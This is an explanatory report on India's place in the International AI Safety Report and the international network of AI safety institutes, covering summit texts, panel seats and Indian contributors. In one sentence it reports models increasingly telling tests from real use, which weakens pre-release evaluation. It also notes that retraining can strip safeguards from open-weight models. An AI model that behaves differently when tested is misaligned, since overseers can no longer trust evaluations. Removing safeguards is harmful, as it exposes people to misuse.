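# India, the International AI Safety Report and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

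## The Report and the network: what they are and how each began

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that work together on methods for testing such systems. India has a nominee on the panel that advises the Report, but it was not on the network's published list of members in February 2026. That month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and the network planned to meet there.

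Both projects go back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. India attended and is listed at the end of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). India was among the governments that backed the Report at the summit, but not among the smaller group that agreed to work together on testing AI models.

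### What the Report is

As host of the summit, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair what it then called a "State of the Science" report. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio and his writers were to summarise existing research and identify priorities for further work, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. Representatives of the attending countries and other partner countries would advise him, and the UK would set up the secretariat.

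Three editions have come out. The interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for the second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition had 96 expert contributors and came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the third summit, in Paris. The second full edition followed in February 2026, ahead of the summit in New Delhi.

The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covered a fairly broad range of its risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) focused more narrowly on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

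Bengio and colleagues explain the Report's purpose by what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave their people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The Report therefore sets out what researchers know and where the gaps are, and leaves policy choices to governments.

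More than 30 people write the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations, and to a group of Senior Advisers, who are researchers not nominated by a government. Companies and civil society groups also comment. The writers take up this feedback "where appropriate". If experts still disagree, the writers may record the dissent under the procedures described in the UK Government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

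The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the International AI Safety Report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Like the IPCC, the Report reviews published research. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government has that power over the Report, and a government that nominates a panel member does not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

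### What a national safety institute does

A national safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models for risk and develops the science of measuring them. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), divided the institutes' work into research on how to make and measure safe models, testing of new models with the companies that build them (ideally before release), and guidance for government and industry. The UK launched its institute at the Bletchley Park summit, and the US announced one at the same time.

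AI safety institutes vary a good deal in form from country to country. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), an essay for Carnegie India, compares several. The US put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The European Union's AI Office, which serves as its safety institute, has legal powers under the AI Act, whereas the UK institute has no regulatory powers. India announced an institute in January 2025 but had not formally set it up as of October 2026.

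In a 2024 trial, for example, technical staff from the US, UK and Singaporean institutes led an evaluation of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its tendency toward "closed-domain" hallucination, which means inventing claims that a supplied text does not support. To measure this, evaluators typically give the model a passage, ask questions it should answer from that passage alone, and count the answers that go beyond it.

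To produce the count, evaluators have to choose the wording of the questions, the settings of the model and the rule for marking an answer wrong. They also have to decide whether to measure the best performance they can get from the model or the performance an ordinary user would get. NIST reported in its November 2024 fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, that the evaluators found small differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes that make these choices differently can therefore publish different scores for the same model. The practical case for a network is that its members can agree on methods and check one another's.

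### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network grew out of a smaller session on the second day at Bletchley Park, where ten countries and the EU met with AI companies to discuss testing the next generation of models before and after release. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, the governments planned to work towards shared testing methods and to pass on results when it was safe to do so.

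These same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session of the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. They issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) and annexed a shorter text, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In the Statement of Intent, they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed things such partners might do, including sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. The text does not define a key partner or set criteria for joining. CSIS remarked that it did not define specific goals or mechanisms either.

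The network's members were nearly the same as the parties to the Seoul Statement of Intent. In September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as a member, although it was not a party to the statement. Germany and Italy were parties but did not become members in their own right. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by IAPS, another think tank, points out that they take part only through the EU.

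The US institute chaired the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation. The second term covers members that had no body called a safety institute at that point; CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were to come. The members agreed on four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. NIST announced that scientists from governments outside the network would join the San Francisco meeting, so attending a network event does not prove membership.

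People already disagreed about how much a seat was worth. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, another Carnegie India essay, reported a growing sense among experts that this group might set global standards for AI safety. Others he had heard expected at most some shared norms, which national governments would consider when writing or revising their own rules.

### The new name and the members in 2026

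In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took on the new role of Network Coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the network's stated work now centred on measuring what AI systems can do.

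Members agreed mostly on points of sound method. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them: evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it, disclose enough for others to repeat it, estimate uncertainty, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. Members and companies had not settled how to test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model alone, or whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm.

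NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would use the network to promote practices that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. So at least one leading member sees the network as a foreign policy tool as well as a technical forum.

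NIST listed the members on 13 February 2026. They were the same ten that had founded the network:

- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- South Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

India is not on the list, but the network's members were next due to meet there. UK AISI announced that they would gather at the AI Impact Summit to compare lessons and agree priorities for the next phase of work.

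### What India signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The summit documents are political statements, not treaties, and a country "signs" one by being listed among its parties. They also include the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, which ministers of a much wider group issued on 22 May 2024, the day after the leaders' session. The following result comes from the country lists in the six texts.

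| Document | Date | Parties | Is India a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| "State of the Science" statement, the origin of the Report | 2 November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Safety Testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
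| Seoul Statement of Intent, the origin of the network | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |

India joined the three broad texts and none of the three narrow ones. This split was already visible in 2023. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that all the countries present welcomed the plan for the Report, but only "a number of countries" agreed to state-led testing of new models.

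The Ministerial Statement is the only one of India's three texts that deals with safety institutes. In it, the ministers affirmed the "unique role" of such institutes and planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets through them or through "other relevant institutions". They also noted the interim edition of the Report and looked forward to the full one. India thus supported the idea of safety institutes cooperating across borders, but it was not a party to the text that proposed the network.

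Mohanty and Bharadwaj reasonably took India's participation as a sign of political appetite for an Indian institute. They went a little too far in saying that the Bletchley Declaration also endorses safety institutes. The Declaration does not mention them, and the closest it comes is a line about developing "relevant public sector capability". All the Bletchley countries, including India, did promise to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research", but this was a general aim, and agreeing to it did not make India a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded a year later.

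Governments nominate people to the Report's panel, while an institute or a government office represents each member of the network. The UK Government describes the panel as nominees of the nations invited to Bletchley Park, together with representatives of the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The panel for the 2025 edition had nominees from 30 countries, the 29 in the "State of the Science" statement plus New Zealand. India's nominee was Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

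The number of countries on the panel fell to 29 in the 2026 edition because the US was no longer included. In February 2026 the US was therefore in the network but not on the panel, and India was in the opposite position. Sixteen of the 29 panel countries, including Brazil, China, Indonesia, Israel and Switzerland, were not in the network, either directly or through the EU. Most panel countries outside the EU were not in the network.

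## India's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel

India's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel lets one Indian expert comment on the International AI Safety Report before publication. Neither the expert nor the Indian government can vote on the text. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, has held the seat for all three editions.

### What a panel member can do

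The rules are in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. Panel members should meet at least twice during work on each edition, and Bengio chairs the meetings. He has the final decision on the Report's scope, writers and content, including the wording.

An edition passes through the panel roughly as follows:

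1. The Chair appoints the writers and Senior Advisers, and settles the scope with the panel's advice.
2. Panel members read drafts and comment on them.
3. The Secretariat, which the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila staff, collects the comments and coordinates the edits.
4. If members disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides.
5. Panel members see a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can ask for a note of the objection in the Report, in a footnote or an appendix.

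A member who loses an argument therefore cannot remove a sentence or delay publication, but he can get a footnote, which is useful because it would tell readers that a government's nominee disputed a finding. The UK Government's page about the interim edition overstates the panel's role by describing it as overseeing the work. Under the procedures, the Chair oversees the Report and the panel advises him.

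The interim edition of May 2024 had a section headed "Differing views". The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions do not list one. Panel members may still have disagreed, but used footnotes or decided that a point was not worth a public objection. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

These rules may not have governed the 2026 edition. The UK Government wrote them for the interim and 2025 editions and planned to review them before any others. When it updated its notice about the panel in July 2025, with the next edition already planned, the only change it recorded was a new list of members. The 2024 rules are probably still the best guide to what India's nominee could do.

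The panel's influence over scope may also have shrunk. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) thanked the panel for first shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The word "technical" is probably there to keep the nominating governments clear of policy positions, since the next sentence says that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. It might also mean that the panel had little to do with the decision to drop bias, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition, but this seems less likely. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation", without naming the people he consulted.

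Under the 2024 procedures, membership of the panel should come up for review after each summit. If that rule still applies, India's seat became due for review after the summit India hosted in February 2026.

### Who holds India's seat

The interim and 2025 editions both name Ravindran as India's panel member, as does the UK Government's list of panel members dated 4 July 2025.

The contributors page of the 2026 edition lists the countries on the panel but not their representatives, and refers readers to a website for the names. The suggested citation at the back does include names. It lists 32 people alphabetically after the Senior Advisers, from Aguirre to Zhu, including "B. Ravindran". That matches the size of the panel, as Bengio and colleagues write in their abstract that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative. The Australian government's web page on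 the 2026 Report also confirms that Liming Zhu, the last person listed, was Australia's representative. Ravindran was therefore almost certainly India's nominee for the 2026 edition as well.

He has worked for more than three decades on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward, and he heads IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). He has often advised the Indian government. According to a biography from HCSS, a Dutch think tank, he chaired a national task force on AI and cybersecurity, sat on another on defence uses of AI, and co-chaired a committee that proposed rules for AI in India's financial markets. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* also lists a government advisory group on an Indian regulatory framework for AI, under the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, and a committee on deepfakes at MeitY, the IT ministry. He also led the committee that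 drafted India's AI governance guidelines.

### An academic among officials

In July 2025 the UK Government had nominees from 28 of the 30 countries on the panel, all except Australia and the Philippines. On a rough count, fifteen of the 28 had chosen someone from a ministry or state agency, or a minister's adviser. Seven had chosen a researcher at a university or research institute: Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea and Spain. (The list gives South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, the Nigerian nominee's job title, apparently by mistake. The two earlier editions list him at Seoul National University.) The others included a Sony executive, nominated by Japan.

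The main argument for giving the seat to an academic is independence. An academic can judge a draft on its evidence without clearing a position with a ministry, and his objections do not commit the government. Ravindran has said publicly that he disagrees with many things in the 2026 Report. A serving official would have found that harder to say, because his own minister wrote a foreword to the report.

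Academics have also stayed on the panel longer than officials. All seven academics on the July 2025 list were on the panel for the interim edition and appear in the citation for the 2026 edition. The UK, the US, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, which sent officials, each changed their nominee at least once between May 2024 and July 2025. An adviser who has read every edition can distinguish changes in the evidence from changes in wording.

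A panel member who is a government official can take the Report's findings to decision-makers more directly. Singapore's nominee, Denise Wong, works at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The EU's nominee, Juha Heikkilä, is an adviser in the AI Office, which also serves as the EU's safety institute, so he works in the same office as the people who would use anything he learns on the panel about testing models. India had announced a safety institute by then but had not set it up, so it could not have nominated anyone from there.

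Ravindran falls somewhere between the two types. His work on government committees gives him far more access than an ordinary professor has, but he can only make recommendations, and a ministry has to act on them. It also makes him less of an outsider, because he led the drafting of India's AI governance guidelines and so has a stake in how well India appears to be handling the risks.

Panel members represent their countries in the sense that their countries picked them, and their comments are not statements of national policy. HCSS writes that Ravindran "represents India" on the panel, and ELLIS (2024), a network of European AI researchers, called its vice-president Nuria Oliver "Spain's representative". The UK Government also uses the word "representative" in its procedures, which include nothing about members taking instructions from their governments.

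### Two cases that do not count as India's seat

Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, has been on the panel since the interim edition. The UN nominated him, and he is its Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Because seats are counted by who nominated the member, not by nationality, he does not hold a second seat for India, and his membership is not evidence of India's engagement with the Report.

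Ravindran's own place on the UN Scientific Panel is easier to confuse with India's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel. The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel, in full the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by a resolution of 26 August 2025. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 members on 4 February 2026, the day after the 2026 Report came out, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February. According to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office. Ravindran is the only member from India, while China, Germany and the US have two each.

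The two panels have similar names and some of the same people, but their rules are quite different. Bengio chairs the Report and, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

| | Expert Advisory Panel of the Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Each country or organisation nominates its own | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
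| Number of members | 32 for the 2026 edition | 40 |
| Capacity in which they sit | Nominee of a country or organisation | Personal |
| Term | No fixed term; review planned after each summit | 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 |
| Task | Comment on a text by independent writers | Issue an annual report of its own |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |

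Ravindran sits on the Report's panel because India chose him, and he comments on what others write. He sits on the UN Scientific Panel in a personal capacity and shares responsibility for what it publishes. The UN post may well give him more influence, and it suits India's general preference for UN forums, but it does not make India a participant in the Report.

The two bodies' work overlaps. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio says he and his colleagues narrowed its scope partly so that it would complement the UN Scientific Panel. Some of the subjects they dropped may therefore reappear in the UN's annual reports, which Ravindran would help write.

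### Promoting the findings in India

Panel members have a second, less noticed duty. According to the UK Government's list of July 2025, they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The 2024 procedures do not include this duty. The UK Government did not specify an audience, a method or a way to check compliance, so a member could meet it with one lecture.

A government web page is one simple way to promote the findings. Australia's summarises the findings of the 2026 Report, names the Australian panel member and lists the Australian organisations that reviewed the draft. The Indian government's IndiaAI portal covered the panel's launch in 2024, before there were any findings to promote.

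The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 3 February 2026) said the 2026 Report's findings would inform discussions at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi later that month. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in his foreword that the Report would be "showcased" there. Both describe plans made before the summit, so they show that the Report's backers wanted an audience in New Delhi, but not what delegates heard or did with it.

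Ravindran led the summit's Safe and Trusted AI working group, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were countries and international organisations, and no companies took part. In December 2025 the group held an official event at IIT Madras on putting AI safety and governance principles into practice, as CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* describes.

In June 2026 he gave Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India a long account of the group's work. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) describes two main results. One is the Trusted AI Commons, a planned repository of benchmarks, testing protocols and good practice, meant especially for countries with few resources or little data. The other is a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. The note lists the issues a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Ravindran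 said almost none of the countries would have supported a prescriptive text.

This was serious work on AI safety, but it is hard to count as promoting the Report. By Ravindran's account, the first draft of the guidance note borrowed principles from India's own governance guidelines. He did not mention the Report as a source for either result. Near the end, Singh asked him for a safety paper that everybody should read and probably had not. He recommended the Report, "particularly the previous version", and added that he disagreed with many things in the current one.

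That is a rather lukewarm way to promote the 2026 edition. He did not explain which things he meant. One guess is that he meant the narrower scope, since the 2025 edition had a section on the global divide in AI research and development, a subject close to his concerns about poorer countries, and the 2026 edition does not. The remark does show that the seat gives India little say over the report's content, since Bengio and his writers published a good deal that India's own nominee does not accept.

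### Did India's summit leave frontier risks behind?

Singh had invited Ravindran to respond to criticism of the summit. She said Western media had described it as an event about access, development and impact that had moved away from Bletchley Park's focus on frontier risks. She told listeners at the start that this criticism was "not right", so she was not a hostile interviewer. The published transcript is machine-generated and may contain errors.

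He first answered that, by his estimate, more than 60 percent of the summit's events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters, all of which help to make AI safe. He did not say how he had arrived at the figure. Carnegie India's written notes to the episode give it as 60 percent on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", leaving out access. The omission matters because the critics had complained that access had pushed safety aside, and a figure that counts sessions on access as sessions on safety cannot answer that complaint.

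His second answer is much better. He argued that opening the summit with existential risk would have been the wrong start for countries where AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services. People there need to know which safeguards to put in place as they begin to use these systems. They also lack the tools to find out, because there are few datasets and benchmarks for testing a model under local conditions. A model that performs well in English in a rich country may fail in a rural clinic, so it needs to be tested for that setting. He added that people will not trust a system unless they can see that it is safe. These concerns are also part of safety, so putting them first is not a retreat from it.

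But the critics' charge was about frontier risks in particular, and they have a good case. The 2026 Report has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. None of the results Ravindran described is aimed mainly at these dangers. The Trusted AI Commons would help people test frontier models, but for use in the Global South. The companies that signed the summit's Frontier AI Commitments agreed to consider the Global South and to track and publish how people use their models. Ravindran called the commitments "lightweight" and said that two companies had declined to sign. He defended the tracking by arguing that governments need to know where AI is used to plan for job losses, which he regards as a safety issue. That is reasonable, but usage figures will not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

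He also accepted part of the charge, agreeing that an exclusive focus on safety might have been counterproductive at a summit in the Global South, and said he was glad of the broader framing. He gave the example of opening with a "0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" as the wrong way to address such an audience. He cited no source for the figure and probably meant it as a caricature. But the example makes the choice of framing look easier than it was, because frontier risks include much more than human extinction and some were already causing harm.

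Cyberattacks are the clearest example. Singh asked about models that had appeared in the months after the summit and could find software vulnerabilities on their own and exploit them in several steps. Ravindran compared such developments to "black swan events", which nobody can plan for. He may be right about the speed and the particular models, but Bengio and colleagues had reported in early February, before the summit, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. Ravindran was on the panel that reviewed their text, in which they also warned that testing before release was becoming less reliable because models could more often tell a test from real use.

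In the same conversation he gave a good reason for India to care about frontier risks. India depends on foreign frontier models to find the weaknesses in its own software, and two countries control the most capable ones. He thought India should try to join those two, and perhaps use access to its large market as leverage in the meantime. He did not think the new capabilities would be catastrophic. He expected that, after some disruption, developers would run every piece of code through automated checks for vulnerabilities.

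The summit therefore did not ignore safety, but the charge is largely right if it means that frontier risks were not at its centre. Even the work the summit took on was short of money. Ravindran said that the Trusted AI Commons had not received enough funding for development work, so it would begin by collecting existing tools. It had still not launched in June 2026. Ravindran hoped that the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, would bring more results that people could act on and a broader commitment of resources to carry them forward.

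## What Indian contributors added to the Report

India was more visible in the 2026 edition than in the two before it. Two Indian organisations, Digital Futures Lab and NASSCOM, reviewed a draft, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, wrote a foreword. No edition has had a writer from an Indian institution. The Report lists its reviewers but does not include their comments, so readers cannot tell which passages, if any, the Indian reviewers changed.

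### Who counts as an Indian contributor

A contribution here means a role or text that appears in the Report's front pages: writing the Report, sitting on its panel, serving as a Senior Adviser, reviewing a draft for an outside organisation, or supplying a foreword. The count below leaves out citations because a researcher in Bengaluru whose paper is cited may have taken no part in the Report and may not know about the citation.

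This count includes people affiliated with Indian institutions and people who have made their own ties to India public. It does not rely on names or descent. The Report lists contributors' institutions but not their nationalities, and an Indian surname at an American university is poor evidence of citizenship and no evidence of whom that person represents.

Counting by website would also wrongly add two Indian contributors. Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues on its site as a publication by Scott Singer and Jane Munga. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list both under the Endowment itself, Singer as a writer and Munga as a Senior Adviser, and Singer works mainly on China.

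The 2026 edition also thanks about 70 informal reviewers, but the rule cannot count them because their institutions aren't listed. Some may work in India, so the figures for that edition are a minimum.

### The count, edition by edition

Besides the three editions, Bengio and his writers published two shorter papers in late 2025 on developments between editions. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, covered safeguards and risk management.

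| Role | Interim edition, May 2024 | 2025 edition | Key Updates, October and November 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers at Indian institutions | None | None | None | None |
| India's panel member | Ravindran | Ravindran | Probably Ravindran | Ravindran |
| Senior Advisers at Indian institutions | None | None | None | None |
| Senior Adviser with professional ties to India | Vidushi Marda | Vidushi Marda | Vidushi Marda | Vidushi Marda |
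| Indian organisations among outside reviewers | None | None | None | Digital Futures Lab, NASSCOM |
| Foreword by an Indian minister | No | No | No | Yes |

(The Key Updates do not name the panel's members. Ravindran held India's seat in July 2025, three months before the earlier of them.)

The empty top row matters most, because the writers and the Chair had full discretion over the content. Australia, Brazil, Japan and South Korea also had no institutions represented among the writers. Nearly all of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition work at institutions in North America or Europe, and the clearest exception works at Concordia AI in Beijing.

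India's absence from the Senior Advisers is harder to explain in that way. The 2026 list includes advisers at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing. India's absence suggests that Bengio's search for advisers outside the West reached Latin America and China before Indian universities. It does not show that the Indian government lacked interest, because Bengio, as Chair, appoints the Senior Advisers.

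### Vidushi Marda's advice

Marda, a lawyer who works on technology regulation and fundamental rights, has been a Senior Adviser to all three editions and both Key Updates. They list her at two organisations, neither of them Indian. The interim edition lists her at REAL ML, a nonprofit that turns research on algorithmic accountability into practical measures. The later texts list her at AI Collaborative, which began in 2023 as part of eBay co-founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network, according to InfluenceWatch's *AI Collaborative*, a profile on a conservative website.

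Her ties to India come from her work. The Carnegie Endowment lists her as a former nonresident research analyst at Carnegie India. *Vidushi Marda*, an older biography from the Social Science Research Council, describes her research there on how law enforcement in India uses new technologies. Data & Society, a New York research institute she advises, credits her with pioneering research on machine learning in non-Western countries, including India, China and Myanmar, and notes that the Supreme Court of India cited her work in a historic ruling on the right to privacy.

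The Report has had an adviser who knows Indian law and policing well, and she has stayed as long as Ravindran has. But the Indian government did not nominate her and cannot count her advice as its own. Her expertise also fits the interim and 2025 editions better than the 2026 edition, because they had sections on bias and privacy, which are close to the centre of her field, and the 2026 edition has neither. She would still have had plenty to review in it, such as the new section on risks to human autonomy.

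### Digital Futures Lab and NASSCOM

The list of outside reviewers has grown with each edition. In the interim edition, the Secretariat thanked five organisations for their comments, all of them in the UK, so the absence of Indian organisations means little. Their absence from the 2025 edition means more, because its reviewers were 19 civil society groups and 14 companies, including groups from Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye. In 2026 the civil society list grew to 30, and two of the new organisations were Indian.

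Digital Futures Lab is a research collective that studies how new technologies affect society in India and other countries of the Global South. NASSCOM is the trade association of India's technology industry. The Report lists both under civil society, which is slightly odd for NASSCOM, since its members are companies. The industry list has 18 companies, including Naver and LG AI Research from South Korea and Qhala from Kenya, but no recognisably Indian one, so a reader who looked only at that list would miss Indian business's part in the review.

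These two organisations probably joined as part of a wider effort to find reviewers outside Europe and North America, because the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia appeared on the list at the same time. As reviewers, the two organisations had less standing than a panel member, who can ask for a footnote recording an objection.

They were not entirely separate from India's panel member either. Urvashi Aneja, who founded and runs Digital Futures Lab, is also an associate research fellow at the centre that Ravindran heads, according to CeRAI's *Urvashi Aneja*. Such ties are normal in a small field, but they mean that comments from Ravindran and from Digital Futures Lab may reflect some of the same conversations.

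Aneja has said publicly what she thinks international work on AI safety leaves out, though she was not speaking about the Report in particular. On 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit, she launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has a machine-made transcript of the launch. She argued that organisations close to where people use AI can find risks that laboratory tests miss. Another speaker, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, gave an example. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken would say words that literally mean "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that translates them word for word could miss an emergency.

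Three months later the network announced the Global South AI Safety Report. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), it will look at how people build and use AI in the Global South, classify the harms specific to those settings, and assess where existing safety frameworks fall short. The first edition should come out before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. These plans are the best available clue to what Digital Futures Lab found missing from the International AI Safety Report, though the new report could equally be meant as a supplement.

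### What Vaishnaw endorsed in his foreword

Vaishnaw contributed a foreword largely because India was about to host the next summit. In each edition, a minister from the upcoming host country has written or co-written a foreword: Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea in the interim edition, Clara Chappaz of France in 2025, and Vaishnaw in 2026. A UK minister has also done so every time. The foreword therefore shows that India was the host and was willing to put its name to the Report publicly, but not that it had a special part in preparing the text. If the pattern holds, a Swiss minister will write or co-write a foreword to the next edition.

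It is a short text of under 200 words, but its content is more specific than a courtesy required. Vaishnaw picks out three methods as "practical approaches" to reducing serious failures: model evaluations, dangerous capability thresholds and if-then commitments. They fit together as follows:

1. A developer decides in advance what level of ability would make a model dangerous, for instance real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon. This is the threshold.
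2. The developer tests each new model against it before release. This is the evaluation.
3. If the tests show that the model has reached the threshold, or cannot rule it out, then the developer applies protections it has already promised, or holds the model back. This is the if-then commitment.

In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone make biological weapons, so they released the models with stronger safeguards.

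These methods belong to the frontier-risk agenda that began at Bletchley Park. Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, called them practical in the same month that India hosted a summit which critics accused of leaving that agenda behind. He also accepts that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature", and writes that the gaps need attention "alongside innovation". He approves of the methods but does not promise that India will set thresholds, require evaluations or ask anything of the companies that sell AI there. Nor does he mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute, although his ministry announced it and it is the obvious body to run evaluations.

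He adds two sentences about India and the Global South. In them he connects AI safety with inclusion and "institutional readiness", and calls for responsible openness of models, fair access to data and compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI systems), and international cooperation. He also says that safety is tied to safety, which is presumably a slip.

Openness is hard to reconcile with the methods he praised. Open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, suit India because Indian developers can adapt them to local needs without permission from a foreign company. But if-then commitments assume that a developer can add protections after a bad test result, and the developer loses that control once the parameters are public. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that people can undo some protections by retraining an open-weight model on fewer than 100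 examples. They also found that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A government that wants both openness and thresholds has to decide when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly, and the word "responsible" in the foreword does not settle that question.

Vaishnaw also somewhat overstates what the edition covers. He writes that it reviews the concentration of power, along with effects on labour markets and human autonomy. Labour markets and autonomy each have a section, but concentration of power does not, although the 2025 edition had a section on market concentration. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch, Bengio worried that companies could use AI to build monopolies and politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power. He thinks these issues get less attention than they deserve.

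The launch announcement from PR Newswire quotes Vaishnaw at length. The quotation repeats the foreword nearly word for word, without the opening paragraphs, so it is not a second Indian statement.

### What the narrower scope cost India

The 2026 edition covers some of the things requested in the foreword less than the previous edition did. The page counts below come from the two tables of contents and are rough because the editions have different layouts.

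| Theme that Indian officials stress | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Section on bias, about 8 pages | No section |
| Access to compute and data | Section on the global divide in AI research and development, about 4 pages | No section |
| Concentration of power | Section on market concentration, about 5 pages | No section |
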